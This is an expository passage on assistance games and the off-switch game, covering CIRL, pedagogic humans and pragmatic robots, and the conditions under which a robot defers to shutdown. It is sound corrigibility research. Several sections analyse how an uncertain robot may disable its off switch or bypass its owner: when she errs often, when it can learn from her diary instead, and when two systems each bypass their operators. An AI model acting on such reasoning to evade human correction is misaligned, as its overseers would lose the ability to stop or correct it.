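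Suppose the owner of a household robot wants help cleaning either the kitchen or the study. The robot gives each a probability of 50%. In the first round it fetches a dustpan, which it will need in either room, while she carries a plate to the sink. The robot's model of her gives an 80% chance that she would start with the plate if she cared about the kitchen and a 30% chance if she cared about the study. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the kitchen rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. In the second round the robot starts on the kitchen.

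The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward counts towards its score. In the formal definition, its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. If it could see the reward after each step, it could often work out θ from the rewards and would have little need to watch the human.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the game includes no separate bonus for either. Economists have long studied a similar relationship between an employer (the principal) and an employee (the agent). An employee has her own desires, so the employer has to design incentives for her to do what he wants. The robot in a CIRL game has no desires of its own, so everything that goes wrong between the players happens because the robot doesn't know θ, which the human does.

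The definition also assumes that θ never changes, that the human knows it exactly, and that somebody can build a robot whose objective is the shared reward.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. In general, this is extremely hard when the two players see different things. If two robots search a building with separate sensors, for example, each must estimate what the other has seen, what the other thinks it has seen, and so on. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a decentralised POMDP, and general algorithms for it take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

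Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a CIRL game is much easier to solve, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Their first theorem is that for any CIRL game there is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states in which a single decision-maker can achieve the same total reward as any pair of policies in the game.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if you care about the kitchen, carry the plate; if you care about the study, pick up the papers". She applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator can reproduce any robot policy, since the robot knows nothing that the coordinator does not, and any human policy, by writing down what she would do for each possible θ. The two players can also carry out any plan of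 the coordinator's by working out its instructions for themselves. The coordinator therefore does exactly as well as the best pair of players, and it faces an ordinary POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state.

An optimal policy for a POMDP was already known to need only the current belief. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself in the human's case. If the robot has become 73% sure about the kitchen, it does not matter whether the evidence was a plate or a remark about dinner, so the robot can discard the evidence and keep the probability.

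In a general decentralised problem, the coordinator would also have to treat each player's private history of observations as hidden, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A player who can observe ten different things at each step has 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. By contrast, a CIRL game with 1,000 states and 50 possible values of θ has 50,000 hidden states however long it lasts.

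The drawback is that the coordinator has more actions to choose from, because it must choose a whole rule for the human at every step. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses a cooking game in which each player can prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. With two possible recipes there are 4² = 16 rules for the human, and so 64 combinations of a rule with a robot action. With ten recipes there would be more than four million combinations. The thesis also shows how to avoid this growth. Since the human knows θ, an algorithm can calculate her best action for each recipe directly instead of listing the rules, so it only has to search the robot's four actions. Even so, POMDPs are so hard to solve that only small games can be solved exactly, and larger ones need approximate methods.

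### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that acting like an expert can be the wrong way to teach. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A total of p paperclips and q staples is worth

θp + (1 − θ)q

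where θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she prefers paperclips. The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely.

The robot gets no more information after her move, so it acts on the average of its belief about θ. Suppose it uses IRL and expects her to make whatever is worth most to her at that moment. Such a person would make two paperclips when θ is above 0.5, two staples when it is below, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. When it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

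She can work this out in advance, so she is really choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The robot makes | Total value | Value at θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 44.16 |

At θ = 0.52 she slightly prefers paperclips. The expert's choice is immediately worth 1.04 to her, while making one of each is worth 1. But if she makes one of each, the robot then makes 50 of each, so she loses 0.04 at first but her total rises from 47.84 to 51.

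Teaching is the best choice when 51 is more than both alternatives. It beats the paperclips when 92θ < 51, or θ < 51/92, and it beats the staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92. So she should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554), whereas the expert would do so only at a single value of θ.

The robot has no reason to change its behaviour once it knows that she is teaching. If it sees one of each, it thinks θ lies in that range, but the average value of θ is still 0.5 and 50 of each is still best. If it sees two paperclips, the average rises to about 0.78 and it still makes 90 paperclips. Each player is therefore doing as well as possible given what the other does, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The expert and the IRL robot are not in equilibrium, because the expert could do better by teaching.

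The gain from teaching is modest here. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the robot produce 69 units of value, while the teacher and the robot produce about 69.27. If the robot knew θ exactly, the average would rise only to about 69.28, so the teacher's choice of two items gives the robot nearly all the information it can use.

Teaching made a larger difference in an experiment with a simulated robot on a grid. A simulated person steered the robot for half of the available steps, and then the robot acted alone from a random square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator, who considered what the robot would infer, visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions with three features each, the robot's average regret (the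 reward it lost by not knowing θ) was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption, because doing so gets them better results.

### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

In the office-supplies example, the person adapts to a robot that takes her behaviour at face value. The robot can adapt as well. If somebody says she ate some of the biscuits, a listener concludes she did not eat all of them, since she would have said so if she had. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to actions. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A pragmatic robot takes this into account when interpreting her actions, while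 a literal robot, like plain IRL, interprets them as though she were working alone.

This could lead to an endless regress, in which the robot reasons about her beliefs about its beliefs about her. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by borrowing a model from cognitive scientists who study how people teach one another. The human is noisily rational, which means that she chooses better actions more often but not always:

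P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

Q is the total reward the pair can expect after these actions, b is the robot's belief, and β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. She is pedagogic because Q depends on b. An action that makes the robot's belief more accurate leads to better help later, so it has a higher Q and she is more likely to choose it.

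The robot uses the same formula to interpret her. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability that she would have acted as she did if that θ were true. This is circular, since Q and the robot's interpretation depend on each other. The solution is a set of values at which the two agree, which an algorithm can find by working backwards from the last step of the game.

In one of their examples, a person wants soup, but the robot at first thinks she wants salad, which is the only one of the two dishes that needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot infers nothing from this and continues making salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that she must want soup and makes that instead.

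Fisac and colleagues also computed how often the human and robot would cook the right one of four dishes. With β = 5, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46% for an expert human and a literal robot. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%. Even with a perfectly rational human, the literal robot succeeded only 71% of the time, so human error does not explain its failures. These figures come from simulated people who behave exactly as the robot expects, so they are an upper limit on how well such a robot could do with real people.

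A pragmatic robot can also be easier to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top would be equally good.

She puts her block at the side. A literal robot expects somebody who wanted the other shape to do this half the time, so if b was its probability for her shape, the new probability is

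b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.3, this is only 0.46, and the robot builds the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would not have helped, because her shape has no block there. Whenever b starts below one third, she cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape, even if the robot assumes she is more rational. A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, since that would have left no doubt, so it takes a block at the side as a clear sign of the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a class of games like this one, the robot can identify the goal in a single step.

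The same reasoning can mislead the robot. Somebody who wanted the other shape and wasn't trying to teach the robot would still put her block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot would then build the wrong shape, while the literal robot with b = 0.3 would build the right one. Other alignment researchers have doubted pragmatic robots for this reason. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what a person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. That is a good answer for somebody who has learned how the robot interprets her actions, but for a new user, a robot that reacts strongly to signals she did not mean to send may be worse than one that reacts weakly.

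### Assistance compared with learning a reward first

Many systems first use human feedback to estimate a reward function and then optimise the estimate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer, usually works this way. In an assistance game, the robot instead learns and acts at the same time.

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) argue that combining the two helps a robot because it can then consider how its actions affect what it will learn. They describe three advantages, which the cooking game can illustrate.

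The robot can start work before it knows exactly what its owner wants. If she is out and may want either a sandwich or soup, it can prepare the bread and meat that both recipes need, and leave the tomatoes until she comes home and it can find out which she wants. A system that must settle on a reward function before it acts would have to wait or guess.

It can also ask only the questions that matter. Asking whether she likes basil in her soup is useful only if she wants soup and there is basil in the house. A system whose learning stage aims simply to reduce uncertainty about her tastes might ask anyway.

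The robot can learn from what the human does as a normal part of the task, such as reaching for a tomato, as well as from the answers and ratings she gives as feedback.

A robot in an assistance game can choose to learn first and act afterwards. The best policy in the game therefore has an expected reward at least as high as the best two-stage plan of this kind that uses the same actions and the same model of the human. But finding the best policy may take far more computation than a two-stage method needs, so a designer with limited computing power could still get better results from a good reward learner than from a poor approximation to an assistance game.

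*AssistanceZero* (2025), which applies assistance games on a larger scale, compares them with tools that autocomplete a user's work. These tools predict what the user would do next and do it for her. A helper should often do something different that complements her actions, as a cook's assistant washes the pans while the cook chops.

### The hidden-goal model

The idea of treating a person's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP is older than CIRL. Alan Fern of Oregon State University and his colleagues proposed it in a 2007 conference paper on assistance, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) defined the hidden-goal MDP. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account. In its model, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not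 her goal. They take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best policy is as hard as solving POMDPs in general, even when every action has a predictable result. Their proof relies on an unusual case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Simple methods did well in more ordinary cases. When Fern and colleagues tested assistants with human subjects in two game-like environments and on the task of finding a folder on a computer, the assistants substantially reduced users' effort.

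Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this model as a special case of CIRL in which θ stands for a goal. The main difference is that Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. She need not be rational, but she never changes her behaviour to inform the assistant, so the model leaves out teaching. The advantage is that an assistant that knows her policy only has to respond to it, and the two never need to agree on what her actions mean.

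### What the optimal pair takes for granted

The players in a CIRL game need to agree on their policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. In the proof, an imaginary coordinator gives both players instructions. A designer can program a robot to follow them but can't program its owner. They concede that programming the human is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the solution might help in training people to teach.

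The difficulty would remain even if people were perfectly rational, because a game can have several equilibria. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or red button to ask a robot for a blue or red object. Pressing the button that matches the object seems natural, but if the robot brings the red object whenever she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red. Both conventions work as long as the person and the robot use the same one.

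The office supplies example shows how much value is lost when the two players follow different conventions. Suppose θ is 0.9, so she strongly prefers paperclips. Under the ordinary convention, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 82.8. Under a reversed convention, she makes two staples, which the robot takes as a request for paperclips, and the total is worth 81.2. Neither player could do better by being the only one to abandon the reversed convention. But if she follows the ordinary convention while the robot follows the reversed one, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 staples, and the total is worth 10.8.

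Even players who share a convention may have settled on a poor one. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that in some games, each player can be responding as well as possible to the other even though a different pair of policies would give them both more reward. In his example, a person demonstrates one of several equally good routes across some terrain. If she picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing from her choice and has no reason to attend to it, and if the robot ignores her choice, she has no reason to choose more carefully. They would do better if she used her choice of route to signal whether the robot could cross lava later on.

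People are often good at finding a common convention without discussing it. Fisac and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose them. A robot that shared people's sense of what stands out would rarely adopt the reversed convention, but its designers would first have to describe that sense accurately.

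The players might instead learn to coordinate with practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study an assistant that meets the same person repeatedly and sees only her actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the two achieve over all their meetings and what the best pair of policies would have achieved, and give the first efficient algorithms for this setting that come with a proof. Because the guarantee covers the total, it allows for mistakes in the early rounds, while the players are still learning to understand each other. Such mistakes are acceptable if they only produce too many staples, but not if the first one could be irreversible.

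## Does uncertainty about its objective make a machine accept being switched off?

People can live with a robot's early mistakes if they can switch it off before one becomes irreversible. The coffee robot, with its fixed objective, had a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to keep the switch working, as long as it treats her use of the switch as evidence of what she wants and she does not make too many mistakes.

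### The rules of the game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with one decision for each player. The robot is considering an action, such as throwing out the papers on the study floor, whose value to its owner is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

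| Robot's choice | Value if she would press the switch | Value if she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once covers every way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch beforehand.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U proceed. The expected value of waiting is E[π(U)U], where E means the average over the robot's belief. If the robot does not wait, the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when E[U] is negative. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

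Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits when Δ is positive and decides for itself when Δ is negative.

The result depends on a link between the owner's decision and U. Suppose lightning, rather than the owner, might switch the robot off, and leaves it on with a fixed probability q. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot gains nothing by exposing itself to the lightning. A robot with a fixed objective is in the same position with its owner. If it is certain that the coffee is worth 10, it learns nothing about the coffee when she presses the switch, so shutdown is only a loss to it.

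In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for an addition to an ordinary utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty about U can improve on that result.

### Why a robot should wait for a rational owner

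Suppose the owner is rational, so she lets the robot go ahead when U is zero or more and switches it off when U is negative. By the theorem, Δ is then never negative, whatever the robot believes. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is greater than zero, so waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

To prove this, split the average of U into an expected gain G, which counts every negative value of U as zero, and an expected loss L, which is the average size of the negative values and counts every positive value as zero. Acting at once brings both the gain and the loss, so it is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because she blocks every harmful action. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, and Δ is the smaller of the two:

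Δ = min(G, L)

Neither G nor L can be negative, and both are above zero if U could have either sign.

When the robot in the study was 60% sure that the papers were rubbish, it did best to ask the owner before throwing them out (U = 2 if they were rubbish, −20 if she needed them). Suppose it becomes 95% sure. G is then 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and L is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so throwing them out without asking is worth 0.9, and a robot that could not ask would do it. But asking is worth 1.9, so the robot still lets her decide.

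The incentive can become very small, though. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. For a rational owner, waiting is worth

Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With σ = 2, the robot thinks there is a 31% chance that the action is harmful. Waiting is worth about 1.40 and acting is worth 1, so Δ is about 0.40. With σ = 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and Δ is about 0.004. The robot would still wait, but if interrupting her had a cost of even 0.01, it would act without asking.

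If the robot is certain that U is positive, L and Δ are both zero. It then gains and loses nothing by waiting, and any chance that she will press the switch by mistake makes Δ negative. Even a robot that knows exactly how she ranks outcomes may need a switch, because she may know something about the world that it does not, such as that her passport is under the papers. The game assumes that she knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption.

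### When the owner makes mistakes

A simple case shows how much human error matters. An action is worth +k with probability p > 1/2 and −k otherwise, and the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly reduces the off-switch game to whether the human prefers the action and whether she chooses rationally.

Acting at once is worth pk − (1 − p)k = k(2p − 1). If the robot waits, it gains k when the action is good and she approves it, and loses k when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake:

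p(1 − ε)k − (1 − p)εk = k(p − ε)

Waiting is at least as good as acting only if p − ε ≥ 2p − 1, or equivalently ε ≤ 1 − p. The robot would be wrong with probability 1 − p if it acted, so it waits only if the human's error rate is no higher than its own.

If p = 0.9 and the owner errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.85k, compared with 0.8k for acting. If she errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.7k, so the robot acts without consulting her. Even if she told it to stop, the probability that the action was good would, by Bayes's rule, be (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, and the robot would still favour acting. In this model, the robot bypasses her exactly when it would still favour the action after she had rejected it.

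Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is nearly certain that it should drive there safely, and a toddler who presses a big red button probably isn't responding to a fault in the driving. In the notation above, p is close to 1 and ε is large, so the car should not offer the toddler the switch. Most people would agree, but the same calculation would lead a robot to ignore a competent adult if it overestimated its own judgement or underestimated hers.

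An adult is also more likely to make a mistake when little depends on the decision. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures how *irrational* she is, the reverse of its meaning in the cooking example of the pedagogic human. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows she gets closer to tossing a coin. For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

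Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The term |μ|P(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if lightning overruled it equally often. The other term is what it gains because her decisions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a simple test. The robot is willing to wait if and only if

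|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Suppose μ is positive, so the robot would act if it didn't wait. By waiting, it loses the average of U / (1 + exp(U/β)), which is the value of the actions she blocks. This fraction equals U × exp(−U/2β) divided by a function symmetric around zero. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(−U/2β) moves its centre down by σ²/2β and changes its height. If the new centre is zero, the positive and negative values of U cancel and the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting. If the new centre is above zero, the robot loses value on average by waiting.

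A robot that is fairly confident its action is good defers only to a person who is almost always right. Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value to her has a mean of 1. If the standard deviation σ is 2, the robot defers as long as β, which measures how error-prone she is, is at most 2. At that limit, she would block an action worth 0.5 to her about 44% of the time. If σ is 0.5, the limit on β falls to 0.125, where she would block the same action less than 2% of the time.

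### What matters when the stakes are unequal

Bell curves and this particular pattern of human error are convenient for proofs, but real beliefs and real mistakes may look quite different. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of error. They show that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers:

- the probability p that the action is good
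- the average gain g if it is good
- the average loss l if it is bad
- the probability ε₁ that she blocks a good action
- the probability ε₂ that she allows a bad one

The robot prefers acting at once to waiting when

p × ε₁ × g > (1 − p) × (1 − ε₂) × l

The left side is the good she would prevent by mistake, and the right side is the harm she would rightly prevent. The earlier example, with +k and −k, is the special case where the gain and loss are equal and both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

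Unequal stakes can change the answer. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that it can repair the boiler. A successful repair is worth 10 and a botched one −50, so acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the owner makes either kind of mistake with probability ε, waiting is worth 9 − 14ε, so the robot waits as long as she errs no more than about 36% of the time. With equal stakes and the same 90% confidence, the limit was 10%. The incentive to defer is strongest where the robot recognises that it could do a lot of damage. It gives no protection against damage the robot has not thought of, because that damage does not appear in l.

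Standard game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who errs as a mixture of two rational people, one who wants what is best for her and one who wants the opposite. This gives the right probabilities, but it is an odd way to describe someone who errs because she misread a message on her phone, since she never wanted the worse outcome.

### Learning her preferences before deciding whether to ask

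Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also object that Wängberg's robot never learns the human's preferences. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message made up of her past choices. In their risotto example, she might report that she prefers one amount of butter to another, and the robot uses many such comparisons to estimate how much she would like any given amount. It then considers replacing her best recipe with a new one, and must decide whether to go ahead, do nothing or ask her.

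The human's choices are noisy, both in her message and in her answer to the robot. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is perfectly rational, asking her is never worse than the alternatives. If she is not perfectly rational and the robot is certain of her tastes, asking is never the best choice. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to defer to an imperfect human, but it is not sufficient, because a robot that is only slightly uncertain may do better not to ask a very unreliable person.

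They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never asked her anything, which follows from the proof. Robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes asked. Even a crude approximation of the uncertainty produced decisions close to those of the most accurate method, which is encouraging for designers when exact calculations are impractical.

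Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, because such models risk disabling their own off switches. This goes a little further than their simulation supports, because the simulated robot had no switch to tamper with. They counted its decision not to ask as disabling the switch. A real machine could act without asking and still let its owner turn it off, as a dishwasher does when it starts its next cycle.

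Asking may also take up the owner's time or attention. Benavoli and colleagues show that when it does, a robot without uncertainty will always act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden on her. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for asking, but this might be hard if it asks about every trivial decision.

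### Can a designer simply add more doubt?

Since uncertainty encourages deference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether it is safest to make the robot as uncertain as possible. They simulated a designer who sells robots to customers with different preferences. Each customer gives her robot a noisy indication of what she wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are.

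The robot then has more incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it becomes less valuable to the customer. It is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that distrusts good evidence chooses worse proposals, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The customer can correct a bad proposal by rejecting it if only one action is possible, but if there are a hundred, she may never hear about the good one.

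A designer must therefore make the robot's uncertainty accurate, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and one with too little confidence will not be much use. Customers may notice too little confidence much sooner than too much, so a company that responds to complaints could end up making its robots overconfident.

### Neth's objection: asking may not be worth it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a decision-maker should never expect to do worse by getting free information before choosing. On this view, a robot that lets its owner decide is getting free information about U.

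In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Philosophical Studies, 2025), Neth argues that this reasoning fails because a robot may not value information and, even if it does, may not value deferring.

Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Some philosophers and economists defend other decision theories, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows such a theory may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Neth thinks that designers might have good reasons to build such an agent, since many people care about risk in this way and may want their machines to do so too. Exact Bayesian updating is also often too hard to compute. A sensible robot would take into account that its updating could go wrong, and Neth points out that any chance of this, however small, means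 the robot should reject information in some situation.

These are gaps in a claim that a robot will *always* defer, but they do not show how often it would fail to. A robot that avoids information also does not necessarily resist its owner. Suppose the robot in the study judged each option only by its worst outcome. It would not ask its owner whether to throw out the papers, because she might mistakenly approve and lose some she needed. But she could also lose papers she needed if it threw them out without asking, so it would leave them on the floor.

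Neth's second argument is more damaging because it applies even to a robot that meets all of Good's assumptions. It builds on Russell's example of Rob, an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's version, the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, there is a 90% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

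Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob books the hotel without asking. If Rob were more confident, a smaller error rate would have the same effect.

If ε is 2%, Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said. Hearing the answer is worth 40, the same as booking at once, while obeying it is worth slightly less. Good's theorem concerns a decision-maker who remains free to choose after learning something, but a robot that waits in the off-switch game gives up that freedom. Hearing the answer and obeying it are worth the same only if the human is always right, or at least reliable enough that the robot would choose to obey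 her anyway.

The 1.2% figure depends on how Alice errs. Neth assumes that she is as likely to reject a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If she is noisily rational, most of her mistakes concern hotels she hardly cares about, and those mistakes do little harm. With the same belief about the hotel, Rob would then stop asking her only if she were wrong nearly 8% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues also remove one of Neth's reasons for expecting misleading answers. They show that a person who knows her own preferences generally has no reason to deceive a robot whose only aim is to benefit her. Their result does not rule out misleading answers when she misunderstands herself or the robot mishears her.

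Neth's hotel example does not contradict the mathematics of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had already shown that a robot may bypass a human who makes mistakes. An anonymous referee replied that Rob is right not to defer to somebody whose answers are unreliable. The toddler in the car is an example. Neth answers that this is acceptable only if the robot's starting belief, its prior, is reasonable. Designers wanted an uncertain robot because they could not write down the right reward function. If human signals can mislead, designers have to write down the right prior, and Neth sees no reason to think that this is easier. A robot with a strange prior might be confident in a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and might carry it out without asking.

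Another possible reply is that robots will rarely fail to defer. Neth responds that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume that failures will be rare. He argues that defenders of provably beneficial AI can prove that a machine defers if they make strong assumptions about the machine and the human, but the proof may then not apply to real machines. Weaker assumptions make the proof apply more widely, but it no longer guarantees much. He accepts the broader idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along, and allows that somebody may find assumptions between the two extremes.

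### When the robot can learn from somewhere else

In the off-switch game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, get the information and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot in the study is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish, and that throwing them out is worth +k if they are and −k if they aren't. If the owner errs 5% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 0.85k. The robot could also read her diary, which misleads it about what she wants only 2% of the time, and then decide alone, which is worth 0.88k. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch before it starts reading, because she might otherwise stop it by mistake after it has found the better answer.

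The owner has lost control of the robot, even though it is uncertain, reasons correctly and aims only to benefit her. She might think that it is being remarkably thorough. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override is a cost to agents with many different goals, treats the uncertain robot as the strongest reply to its argument, but adds that the reply depends on what other sources of information the robot has. People leave a lot of evidence about themselves in messages, purchases and photographs, so a capable assistant would seldom have to rely on the switch alone for information. This also raises the question of whether a robot would still defer after learning a lot about its owner.

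### Robots that defer alone but not together

A robot may also face pressure from other machines. In an early version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries with AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. Each system can act, wait for human approval or shut down. If both wait, the countries coordinate and each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, their responses interfere and each gets 3. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4.

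Each system would wait if the other were switched off, since waiting is then worth 5 and acting only 4. Each would also wait if it expected the other to wait. But if it expected the other to act, it would act too, since acting is then worth 3 and waiting only 2. Two systems that defer when alone can therefore both bypass their operators.

These numbers are for rival countries, but Agrawal and colleagues find that the problem can arise even when both machines serve the same person. Machines that defer when alone also defer together if the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values, but they may not if one action changes the value of the other. Testing each machine separately would not reveal this problem.

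### Deference that does not depend on doubt

All these results assume a robot that already aims to maximise what its owner wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to build one. If a company tries and gets the robot's objective slightly wrong, the robot may be very uncertain about its owner's preferences but not care about them, in which case her use of the switch gives it no reason to stop. The paper instead proposes a way to change any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it.

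*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of separate utility functions in a strict order of priority. If keeping the switch working ranks above the task, the robot's confidence in the task no longer matters. This protects the owner from a robot that wrongly believes it knows best, but it would also require the self-driving car to let the toddler switch it off.

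## What if the machine knows more than the person, or misjudges the person?

The robot in the study asks before throwing out the papers because its owner knows whether she needs them. But the robot may have just read the papers, while she has forgotten what is in them. Each then knows something the other doesn't, so her decision may not be the better one. The basic off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has no such knowledge that its owner lacks. It also assumes that the robot has the right model of her, so that it draws the right conclusion when she says no. If either assumption is false, the robot may not defer.

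### When each knows something the other does not

In the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, the robot can still act, wait for the human or switch itself off, but now the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. The human is perfectly rational, there is no penalty for consulting her, and she and the robot have the same goal.

In one of their examples, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works properly on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

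| Her computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is for a crashed computer. Old code on the new version merely fails.

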